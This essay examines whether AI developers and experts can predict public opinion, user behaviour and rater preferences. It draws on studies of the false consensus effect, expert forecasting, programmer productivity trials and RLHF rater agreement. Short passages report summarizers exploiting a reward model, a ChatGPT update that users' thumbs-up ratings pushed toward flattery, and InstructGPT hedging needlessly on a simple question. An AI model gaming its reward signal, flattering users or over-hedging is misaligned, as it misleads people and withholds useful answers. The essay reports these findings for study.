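Most students overestimated how common their own answers were. The correlation between a student's answers and the errors in their estimates averaged 0.16, much weaker than the 0.35 correlation between their answers and the estimates themselves, so a good part of their tendency to take their own answers as typical may have been justified. Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias in advance, showed others the true figure after every estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this measurably reduced the overestimation.

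In another of their experiments, students still relied on their own answers after seeing 20 randomly chosen people all give the same answer. Under Laplace's rule, their own answers should have mattered little by then. If all 20 said yes, a student who would also say yes should estimate that 22/23 of people, or 96%, would say yes, and one who would say no should estimate 21/23, or 91%. A student's own answer should therefore change the estimate by about 4 points, compared with 33 when she had nothing else to go on. Likewise, a developer who has watched 20 randomly chosen users try a feature should give little weight to their own reaction.

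Earlier work that Krueger and Clement describe found that people relied too much on their own views when judging the general population or their own sex, but not when judging the opposite sex. People may therefore be more careful about groups they see as different from themselves. If so, developers who design for an obviously different group, such as small children, could be less prone to this error than those who design for people in general, a group they belong to but may not resemble.

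### Asking managers to empathize

Product teams often try to avoid projecting their own preferences onto customers by imagining themselves as the customer. Johannes Hattula and three colleagues tested this approach with 480 experienced marketing managers in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences* (2015). Their four studies covered product development, communication, pricing and celebrity endorsements.

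The managers first said how much they liked something, such as a product or an advertising campaign. Half of them then described a typical consumer and imagined that person's thoughts and reactions, while the other half got no such instruction. Finally, all of them predicted what consumers would want. The managers who had imagined a consumer relied more on their own preferences than those who hadn't.

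Hattula attributes this to the fact that marketers are consumers too, so when they try to think like a customer, they most easily think of themselves. In two of the studies, the managers also received market research on typical consumers' preferences, and the more empathetic they were, the less they valued it. This result is probably more worrying for a product team, because good customer data should outweigh any one manager's taste.

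These results show how much the managers relied on their own tastes, not how wrong their predictions were. Hoch's experiment suggests that a manager who resembles her customers could predict more accurately by relying more on her own tastes.

Managers projected less when the researchers made them aware of the problem or explicitly told them to set their own preferences aside. That seems to conflict with Krueger and Clement, whose warning didn't help, but the warnings and tasks were different, so both results could be right. Later work suggests that the advice doesn't suit everyone. The American Marketing Association's *How marketers can make better decisions by avoiding the false consensus effect* describes a 2021 paper by Herzog, Hattula and Dahl, who found that trying to suppress one's own preferences reduced projection among marketers who were sure what they liked but could increase it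 among those who were unsure.

Most AI developers are presumably also users of AI, so they too could take their own preferences as typical. A developer who tries to imagine a typical person with a health question may instead imagine herself, with her habit of checking sources and her tolerance for an uncertain answer. But this is an inference from marketing managers, and it might not hold for a team that spends its days reading users' conversations.

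### How unusual developers are

The more developers differ from the people they build for, the more they err by treating their own preferences as typical. Sacher and colleagues' survey of Anthropic staff and US adults, one of the most direct comparisons, found large differences in people's own experience of AI, in addition to the gap over a Nobel-level discovery. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has compared more than 5,000 US adults with about 1,000 AI experts. Wiblin, a podcast host, discussed the results in 2025 with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society.

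| Statement | AI staff or experts | US public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers | Sacher and colleagues |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work | Sacher and colleagues |
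| Highly concerned that AI will lead to job losses | 25% | 56% | Pew |
| Willing to trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% | Pew |

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the Anthropic survey, 1,334 staff from every department and 10,980 US adults took part in August 2026. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", and the published percentages leave those people out. Counting them lowers the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

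Public opinion also changes quickly. When the pollsters repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the figure had risen from 39% in August to 44%, so a developer relying on the August figure would have been 5 points too low.

In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups also largely agreed about what AI can already do, so an Anthropic employee might do quite well at guessing the public's view of today's models from her own opinion. The same method would fail badly for what the public expects by 2030.

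A much larger survey of the public shows the same unevenness. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom the polling company YouGov questioned in late 2025. The group closest to developers may be the roughly 6% of people who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, since the survey had no separate sample of developers. These heavy users were more often young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public.

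Heavy users worried less than the public about every harm on the list. But 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public, and their views on which areas it should regulate were nearly identical to everyone else's. Someone who used heavy users' opinions to predict the public's would be about right on regulation but would underestimate how much the public worries about these harms.

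It is also hard to guess from a developer's background which way her opinions will differ. In the same survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry than people with a high school education or less. A typical AI researcher has an advanced degree and uses AI constantly, so her education suggests she would worry more, while her AI use suggests she would worry less.

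The answers about people's own jobs may be the most relevant to product decisions. Americans were more willing to accept AI in tasks they thought it did well. But even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. A developer who happily hands over any task a model can do well could easily overestimate how many people will accept a feature that does such a task for them.

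Wiblin's interview shows how personal experience can hide a common worry, though he is a podcast host rather than a developer. At first he didn't relate to the fear that AI will weaken people's abilities, because he used AI for hours a day and had never felt more mentally active. In the Anthropic survey, 56% of Americans worried about becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, making it the second most common fear after job losses. Wiblin found the worry easier to understand when he imagined his own child growing up without ever having to do a task unaided. That may have worked better than the marketing managers' exercise because his child's situation would be so clearly different from his own.

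### From different opinions to wrong forecasts

Such differences could distort a forecast. Suppose an Anthropic employee wants to predict what share of US adults expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If she gives equal weight to her colleagues' figure and the public's true figure, her forecast is 0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 39% = 65%, which is 26 percentage points too high. The arithmetic is the same as for the bias weight w, with her colleagues' opinions in place of private knowledge. The equal weights are invented for this example.

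Talking to more colleagues wouldn't help her. If she asked 100 of them and 91 said yes, Laplace's rule would give 92/102, or about 90%, which is a good estimate for Anthropic's staff but a poor one for the public. Dawes's argument for projection applies only if the forecaster belongs to the population she is predicting and has no reason to think she is unusual in it. Her colleagues didn't end up at an AI company by chance, so their agreement is weak evidence about people outside it, although it may well make her more confident.

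A gap between developers' opinions and the public's doesn't prove that developers fail to predict what the public thinks. Many staff at AI companies may know that their views are unusual, because they read the news, argue with their relatives and, in Anthropic's case, work for a company that publishes polls of the public.

Researchers could settle this by adding a question to the staff survey that asks what percentage of US adults will say yes. The average error would show how well staff can predict the public. To test whether projection caused the error, researchers could compare the guesses of the 91% who expect such a discovery with those of the 9% who don't. If the first group guessed 60% and the second 40%, for example, staff would be using their own opinions as evidence, and the first group would be giving those opinions too much weight. If both groups guessed 60%, something else would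 have to explain the error, such as a misleading impression from the news.

One Pew question comes close to testing whether developers take their own preferences as typical. Nearly 80% of the experts said that people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while 27% of US adults said they do. Yam took this gap as a sign that experts overestimate how much the public uses AI. She also mentioned that only 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT.

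However, the comparison doesn't give a forecasting error, because about 80% is the share of experts who chose that description for people in general, not their estimate of how many people use AI that often. The experts might also have been counting spam filters, recommendations and other AI that people don't notice, and Yam said that the public isn't always aware of it. If so, they could be right about how often people encounter AI and still be wrong about what people would report. What people notice usually matters more to a developer who needs to predict complaints or acceptance.

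Experts can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how many of their colleagues share their views. For example, natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 estimated on average that 47% of their field believed scaling could solve nearly everything in it, when only 17% did. Projection can't explain most of this error. Even if every researcher who held that view had guessed 100%, the rest must have guessed about 36% on average to bring the overall figure to 47%. The large majority who rejected the idea therefore thought, on average, that it was at least twice as popular as it was, and they would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their colleagues all agreed with them.

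## Whether experts forecast other people's behaviour better than lay people

The researchers who misjudged their colleagues' opinions in 2022 were experts in language processing, not human behaviour. Economists and psychologists study how people respond to rewards, messages and requests, so one might expect them to make better predictions. An AI company needs to know whether they do in order to decide whose predictions about users to trust.

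### Predicting how hard people will work

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) compared the forecasts of 208 academics, mostly economists and some psychologists, with those of four groups with fewer credentials. They all predicted the results of an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. In the experiment, 9,861 workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered money for points, others offered a donation to the Red Cross, and a few offered neither. One of those few told workers that many people had scored more than 2,000.

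The forecasters first saw the average scores for three versions. Workers scored 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with a bonus of 10 cents per 100 points. The forecasters then predicted the average score for each of the other 15 versions. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at those results until the academics had answered.

| Forecasters | Error, one person (points) | Error, group's average forecast (points) | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
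|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 business (MBA) students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The rank correlation measures how well a forecaster ordered the versions, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. A typical academic's forecasts were much closer to the true scores than a typical online worker's, but they ranked the versions no better. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the online workers' average ranked the versions almost perfectly, and better than the academics' average did.

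The two measures disagree because many online workers had a good sense of which instructions would work better but underestimated everybody's scores. A quarter of them put the overall average at least 200 points too low. Someone who picked random numbers between 1,500 and 2,200 would have had a smaller error (225 points) than the workers did.

These results suggest that an undergraduate can guess about as well as an economist which of four ways to decline a question will work best for the health chatbot. The economist has an advantage in estimating how many users will call the phone line that one version advertises, which the team needs to know to decide how many nurses to hire.

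Among the academics, those who were more senior or more cited didn't predict more accurately. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors, and heavily cited academics did slightly worse than others, though neither difference was clear once DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together. Academics who had published on the subject of a particular version predicted it no better than those who hadn't. Yet the academics expected their most cited colleagues to be more accurate than average and PhD students to be less accurate.

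### Why averaging works

The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the academics. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Call one person's forecast f, the average of everyone's forecasts m, and the truth t. Each person's error then has two parts:

f − t = (f − m) + (m − t)

The first part is how far the person is from the group, and the second is how far the group's average is from the truth. Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives the average of (f − m)², which is the variance of the forecasts, plus (m − t)². The cross term disappears because the distances from the average cancel out. Rearranging gives:

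squared error of the mean forecast = mean squared individual error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three members of the health team predict that 50%, 70% and 90% of users will keep a feature switched on, and the actual figure is 60%. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The mean forecast is 70%, and the variance around it is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3 = 266.7. Subtracting this variance from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean forecast, 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, or an error of 10 points.

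If they instead predict 70%, 80% and 90%, their squared errors are 100, 400 and 900, which average 466.7, but the variance of the forecasts is only 66.7. The squared error of the mean forecast is 466.7 − 66.7 = 400, so the mean forecast is off by 20 points. Averaging helps much less here because all three forecasts are too high, and no average of them can be lower than 70%.

Staff at one AI lab may often be in the second situation, because projection and the curse of knowledge could bias all their forecasts in the same direction.

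In the key-pressing study, averaging the academics' forecasts removed about three-quarters of the squared error. Their mean squared individual error was 49,822, and the squared error of their mean forecast was 12,606. The difference, 37,216, is the variance of their forecasts. Much of the remaining error came from mistakes that most of them shared. For example, they expected workers to score 1,657 points on average for a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, perhaps because they thought so small a payment might insult workers, but workers scored 1,883.

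A company can get most of this benefit by averaging the forecasts of five economists instead of 208. For n economists picked at random, the expected squared error of their average forecast is the part of the error they all share plus the variance of their forecasts divided by n. For five people, that is 12,606 + 37,216 / 5 ≈ 20,049. When DellaVigna and Pope repeatedly drew random groups of five from their data, the figure was 20,046. Averaging five forecasts therefore removes about four-fifths of the error that averaging can remove, provided that people make their forecasts separately.

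For a typical version of the instructions, about 37% of the academics were more accurate than the average forecast. Because these were mostly different people each time, few academics could beat the average across all 15 versions.

### Simple rules against behavioural scientists

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared experts with formulas rather than with lay people. He reanalysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists had predicted experimental results, and one of the five was the key-pressing study.

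For that study, Bowen used a rule that assumes workers respond only to the pay they can expect. It draws straight lines between the three scores that the forecasters had already seen. A bonus of 4 cents per 100 points is a third of the way from 1 cent to 10 cents, so the rule predicts 2,029 + (2,175 − 2,029) / 3 ≈ 2,078 points. The actual score was 2,132. Across all the versions, the rule's mean squared error was 49,865, almost the same as the economists' 49,884. A variant that treats money for the Red Cross like money for oneself had a lower error of 34,639, though the difference from the economists' error could be due to chance.

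This seems to contradict DellaVigna and Pope, who were impressed by the academics' forecasts, because Bowen scored the economists one at a time. A single economist was no more accurate than a line drawn on a graph with a ruler. The academics' average forecast was much more accurate, with a squared error of 12,606, about a third of the better rule's.

Averaging the experts' forecasts would not have corrected their errors in three of Bowen's other studies. All three concerned "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do.

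| What researchers tried | Who predicted | Average effect predicted | Average effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise | 90 practitioners at behavioural science companies | 2.5 extra visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccines | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 |
| 126 trials by two US nudge units | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |

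In each of these studies, always predicting "no effect" would have given a much smaller squared error than a typical expert's forecast. For the gym study, the errors were 0.03 for "no effect" and 6.02 for the typical expert. Even the average of all the experts' forecasts would have been worse than predicting no effect, because the experts shared the same optimism. Their gym predictions were about 2.3 visits a week too high on average, so the squared error of their average forecast would have been at least 2.3², or about 5.3. The same calculation gives at least 5.8 for the flu messages, compared with 4.8 for predicting no effect, and at least 11.4 for the nudge units' trials, compared with 7.5.

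In the fifth study, 76 psychologists estimated how likely each of 44 published findings was to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Their average estimate was 54%, but about 32% of the findings held up. The psychologists would have been more accurate if they had answered 50% every time.

Bowen points out that these were probably hard cases, since researchers tend to run experiments whose results aren't obvious. He also suggests that forecasters thinking about a nudge forget the other influences on behaviour, such as the weather and people's work schedules. A developer predicting how a new feature will change people's habits could easily make the same mistake, because she has spent months thinking about something that is only a small part of a user's day. Her forecast should therefore have to beat the baseline prediction that nothing will change.

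### Predicting what the public will say

Product teams usually need to predict opinions and choices rather than key presses. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2020 study that is closer to this task. The researchers asked about 3,100 German adults whether the government should spend more on schools. One group got no information, another was told that spending was 7,300 euros per student a year, and a third could click to find out. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of 1,024 other adults to predict what share of each group would want more spending.

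| Group | Wanted more spending | Professors' average forecast | Lay people's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the amount | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see the amount | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' average forecasts missed by about 14 points and the lay people's by 27. The professors' advantage didn't depend on whether they specialized in the economics of education. But in a similar survey in 2019, 78% of people wanted more spending, and someone who reused that figure for all three groups would have missed by only 9 points on average.

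Lay people did relatively better at forecasting the differences between the groups, as they had in the key-pressing study. Telling people the amount lowered support by 18 points, while the professors forecast 16 and lay people 6. Giving people the chance to click lowered support by only 5 points, and lay people were closer, forecasting 7 against the professors' 12. Only 23% of people clicked, and the professors may have expected more to do so.

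*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest parallel to product staff guessing what will appeal to an audience. The researchers collected 172 messages on 21 issues, such as student debt and border security. In one example, from Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), a group that wants to legalize marijuana told readers that 66% of Americans already agreed. To measure how persuasive each message was, the researchers showed messages to some of 23,167 people, showed none to the rest, and compared the two groups' opinions.

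Broockman and colleagues had 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 lay people predict how persuasive political messages would be. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Lay people overestimated how persuasive messages were in general, but after adjusting for this, the researchers found no meaningful advantage for the professionals. Experience and expertise in a particular issue did not help either.

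The task may have been unusually hard, because campaigners had already used all of these messages and had presumably discarded the worst ideas. The professionals might be able to spot a hopeless message but not rank the ones that remain. Many product decisions are similar, though, because a team choosing between two wordings of a refusal has usually already rejected the rude ones.

A smaller study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, is more favourable to experts. In it, 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Democrats and Republicans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people, and forecasts tracked the measured effects to some extent. But all groups overestimated the effects, especially for Democrats, whom the messages barely influenced. Professional experience may sometimes improve predictions about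 messages, but the academics and practitioners were still too optimistic, as Bowen found behavioural scientists to be.

### Predicting how AI tools would affect programmers

None of these experiments involved AI. The main scored expert forecasts that did come from a 2025 trial of programmers by Becker and colleagues at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

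| Who predicted | Predicted change in time with AI | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 58 |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 57 |
| The 16 programmers, beforehand | 24% less | 43 |
| "No effect" | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | 19% more | |

The experts had detailed descriptions of the study, but a forecast of "no effect" would again have been more accurate than theirs. The programmers, who knew their own work, were less wrong than the experts, but after the trial they still wrongly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Users' belief that a tool helps them is therefore weak evidence that it does.

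Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them helped explain the slowdown. The programmers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The estimate of the slowdown was imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% more time.

METR's later work, on newer tools, suggests instead that AI saves programmers time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

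Estimates from 2026 are higher still, but none compares people who have AI with people who don't. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions by seven of its own staff to estimate that AI made the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, and treated this as a rough upper limit on the real gain. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned people one of two models for the same programming task. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, or 45% less time.

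The experts' 38% might therefore be about right, or too low, for current tools, but it was a poor forecast of what they were asked to predict. If METR had asked them whether AI would make programmers faster, without giving a date, they could now say they had been right. A forecast of how users will respond should specify the product version and the date, because a new model can change whether the forecast is correct.

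### Which kind of expertise helps

General knowledge of a subject seems to help people judge the size of a response. The academics made smaller errors than most lay groups in the key-pressing study, as did the German professors in the school survey. The way experts reason may partly explain this. Lay people who said they relied on facts or logic predicted that 57% of the uninformed group would want more school spending, compared with 44% for those who followed their gut feeling. The actual figure was 77%. Narrower expertise had no measurable benefit in either study, nor did it help the machine learning experts in the programmer trial.

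Experience with the people or task in question has improved forecasts little. Academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research predicted its workers' behaviour no better than those who hadn't. Some of the online workers did the key-pressing task before making their forecasts, which the academics had expected to help, but it made no noticeable difference. In Germany, people who had just answered the school survey predicted its results only about a point better than people who hadn't. Bowen found that scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points, 1.4 points less than those who had run none, but the difference could be due to chance.

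Data on an audience's past responses may be more useful than time spent with that audience. When Grewenig and colleagues told some lay people about the 78% result from 2019, their forecast for the uninformed group rose from 47% to 53%. This helped more than the other two aids they tested, a one-euro reward for accuracy and taking the survey first. It is strange, though, that people who had just learned that 78% gave an answer the year before still predicted that only 53% would give it now. A product team could likewise see last year's retention figures and give them far too little weight.

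A record of scored forecasts is the best-supported predictor of who will forecast well. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether people who more accurately predicted the result of the 4-cent bonus were also more accurate in their other 14 forecasts. Online workers who were 100 points more accurate on that question were about 31 points more accurate on the others. The figure was 24 points for students and 10 for academics.

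DellaVigna and Pope then used this single score, along with how long people took and how confident they were, to pick the most promising 20% of each group. The selected students' average forecast missed by 73 points on the remaining versions, compared with 95 for the academics. The selected online workers' average also missed by 73, even though online workers as a whole had been the least accurate group. Selection made little difference among the academics, who were more alike in ability.

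All of those forecasts came from one sitting and concerned one task. Someone who is good at predicting key presses may not be good at predicting how patients will react to a refusal, so an AI company would need to score its staff on forecasts about its own users. Staff might also become more cautious once they know how wrong earlier forecasts were. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable AI made their work, and the typical answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the view that knowing about the trial made them more accurate, but they could also be overcorrecting for a result that no longer holds.

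## How well developers' judgments match those of raters and the public

Chatbots are usually trained with a model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. AI companies routinely check the accuracy of this model's predictions, though they may seldom check their employees' predictions of how people will respond. Developers' judgments also affect the training, because developers write the raters' instructions and decide which raters to keep.

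### How a rater's choice becomes a forecast

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. Raters read pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to score summaries in a way that predicted the raters' choices. Finally, they trained the original model to write summaries that scored highly. The reward model replaced the raters in this last stage, which involved a million summaries, more than the raters could have read. They had compared about 65,000 pairs.

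Only the difference between two scores matters. If answers A and B have the scores rA and rB, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose each one. The predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring response is about 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. For example, if the model gives one of the health chatbot's direct answers a score of 3.2 and a refusal a score of 2.2, it predicts that about 73 of 100 raters will choose the direct answer.

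For each choice in the training data, the model's penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the answer the rater picked. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the direct answer and 1.31 if she picks the refusal. A score difference of 3 would reduce the smaller penalty to 0.05 but raise the larger one to 3.05, so a big difference lowers the average penalty only where raters nearly always agree.

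A reward model estimates the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another, so researchers can check its calibration. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Reward models trained only on ratings of helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those also trained on ratings of harm were slightly underconfident. But the models were less accurate when both answers had high scores, which is a problem for a developer choosing between good answers.

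The forecasts can also fail because a system learns to exploit them. As Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers harder against one reward model, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher were the ones raters liked less. One known weakness of their reward models was a bias toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

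A reward model can also predict raters' choices correctly and still score a bad answer above a better one. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of answers in which Anthropic researchers had already picked the better one. In its most confident mistakes, the model gave a thorough but misleading answer a higher score than an honest admission of ignorance. In one pair, the better answer was an apology for not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the worse one was an explanation with subtle errors. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained on too few answers like these. But the model was meant to predict what raters would choose, and it may have done so correctly, since people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues also liked plausible false answers more than refusals.

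### How often researchers and raters agreed

A reward model learns the preferences of the raters who supplied its data, which may differ from those of the developer or of users. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared raters' choices with the developers' own. Raters chose the best of four texts, which were either happy continuations of a story or summaries of a Reddit post. The developers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. According to the paper's main text, they agreed with raters 38% of the time on the stories and 46% on the summaries.

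Those last two figures may be mislabelled. A table in the appendix gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which raters agreed with each other, and 44% and 38% as the rates at which researchers agreed with raters. The table is probably right, because its margins of error fit the amount of data behind each figure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats the main text's version. In both versions, researchers agreed with raters much less often than with each other.

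A year later, Stiennon and colleagues reported far higher agreement on choices between two summaries. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on such choices and 25% on choices among four, so the raw percentages can't be compared directly. The last column applies the same correction for chance used for the health team's forecast of who would stay.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
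|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other, 2019 | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with raters, 2019 (main text) | 4 | 38% and 46% | 0.17 and 0.28 |
| Researchers with raters, 2019 (appendix) | 4 | 44% and 38% | 0.25 and 0.17 |
| Researchers with each other, 2020 | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Researchers with raters, 2020 (one subset) | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with raters, 2020 (all training data) | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
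| Researchers with raters, Anthropic, 2022 | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally often in 2019 and 2020, while their agreement with raters roughly doubled. The often-quoted figure of 77% agreement between raters and researchers comes from one subset of the data. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 73% agreement among researchers, so it doesn't show that raters agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other.

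Even the researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs, so raters had no single "developer's judgment" to match. When the researchers had discussed the summaries together, they agreed about 95% of the time.

These figures measure agreement, because nobody asked the researchers to guess what raters would choose. But the 2019 project did produce the kind of surprise that a forecast would have exposed. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries, but didn't mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers intended, perhaps because raters could quickly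 confirm that a summary was accurate by checking for copied sentences.

Some of the raters' surprising choices may have been reasonable, though. The raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and when Stiennon and colleagues looked at such cases themselves, they generally agreed.

### Why agreement rose

Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement with their raters by teaching them the researchers' standards and keeping those who learned them. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and wrote detailed instructions. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and fired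 the weakest performers.

Anthropic's project did not select raters this way. Bai and colleagues picked raters for the quality of their writing and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Selection may not explain the whole difference between the two projects. Open-ended conversations may be harder to judge than summaries, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the roughly 320 examples behind the figure were unrepresentative.

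Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it was trained on the raters' choices. Training on many people's choices probably averages out some of their individual quirks. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three raters similarly raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had independently matched the researcher 72% of the time, the majority would have matched 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to differ from the researchers in the same ways, or that some pairs were close to a tie for everyone.

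Choosing raters who agree with a developer can make the developer's preferences look more popular than they are. Suppose 100 people apply to rate a health chatbot. Of these, 40 share the development team's preference for honest refusals, and 60 want an answer regardless. The team tests the applicants and keeps the 36 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 who agree with it often enough. Of the 48 raters chosen, 36, or 75%, prefer honest refusals, compared with 40% of the applicants. A reward model trained on these raters' judgments could predict them perfectly and still be badly wrong about what the public prefers.

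OpenAI selected raters this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 raters, partly for how well they agreed with the researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%. The paper reports how often these raters agreed with each other (72.6%), but not how often they agreed with the researchers after hiring. A separate group of raters who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other more often (77.3%). High agreement among raters therefore doesn't show that they share the developer's standards or that screening worked.

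Other results from the project suggest that selecting raters had only a limited effect on the findings. The unscreened raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest, the models' accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. But the raters in that test had all passed the screening, and the unscreened raters came from the same two hiring companies. Neither comparison included ordinary users who had never seen OpenAI's instructions.

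The instructions also shaped raters' judgments. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of what can be known, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this partly explains why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. A developer who likes cautious answers can teach raters to choose them, train a model on those choices, and take the raters' approval as evidence that people like caution.

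Teaching raters a standard makes sense when the standard is hard to dispute, such as whether a summary is accurate. Stiennon and colleagues themselves warn against treating researchers' choices as a "gold standard" when people disagree about what a model should do, and they recommend hiring raters from the groups a system will affect. A company can also collect reactions from its users, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings for the ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025, but users can also reward flattery.

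More recent figures mostly compare raters with each other. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67% on which was safer, but only 62% when they weighed both at once. It also lists better agreement between raters and researchers as an advantage of asking the two questions separately, so clearer questions can raise agreement without selecting raters. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, and language models agreed with people at similar rates, and in one case at 90%. The researcher-rater figures in the table date from 2022 or earlier, so they may not describe current practice.

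### Testing OpenAI's rules on the public

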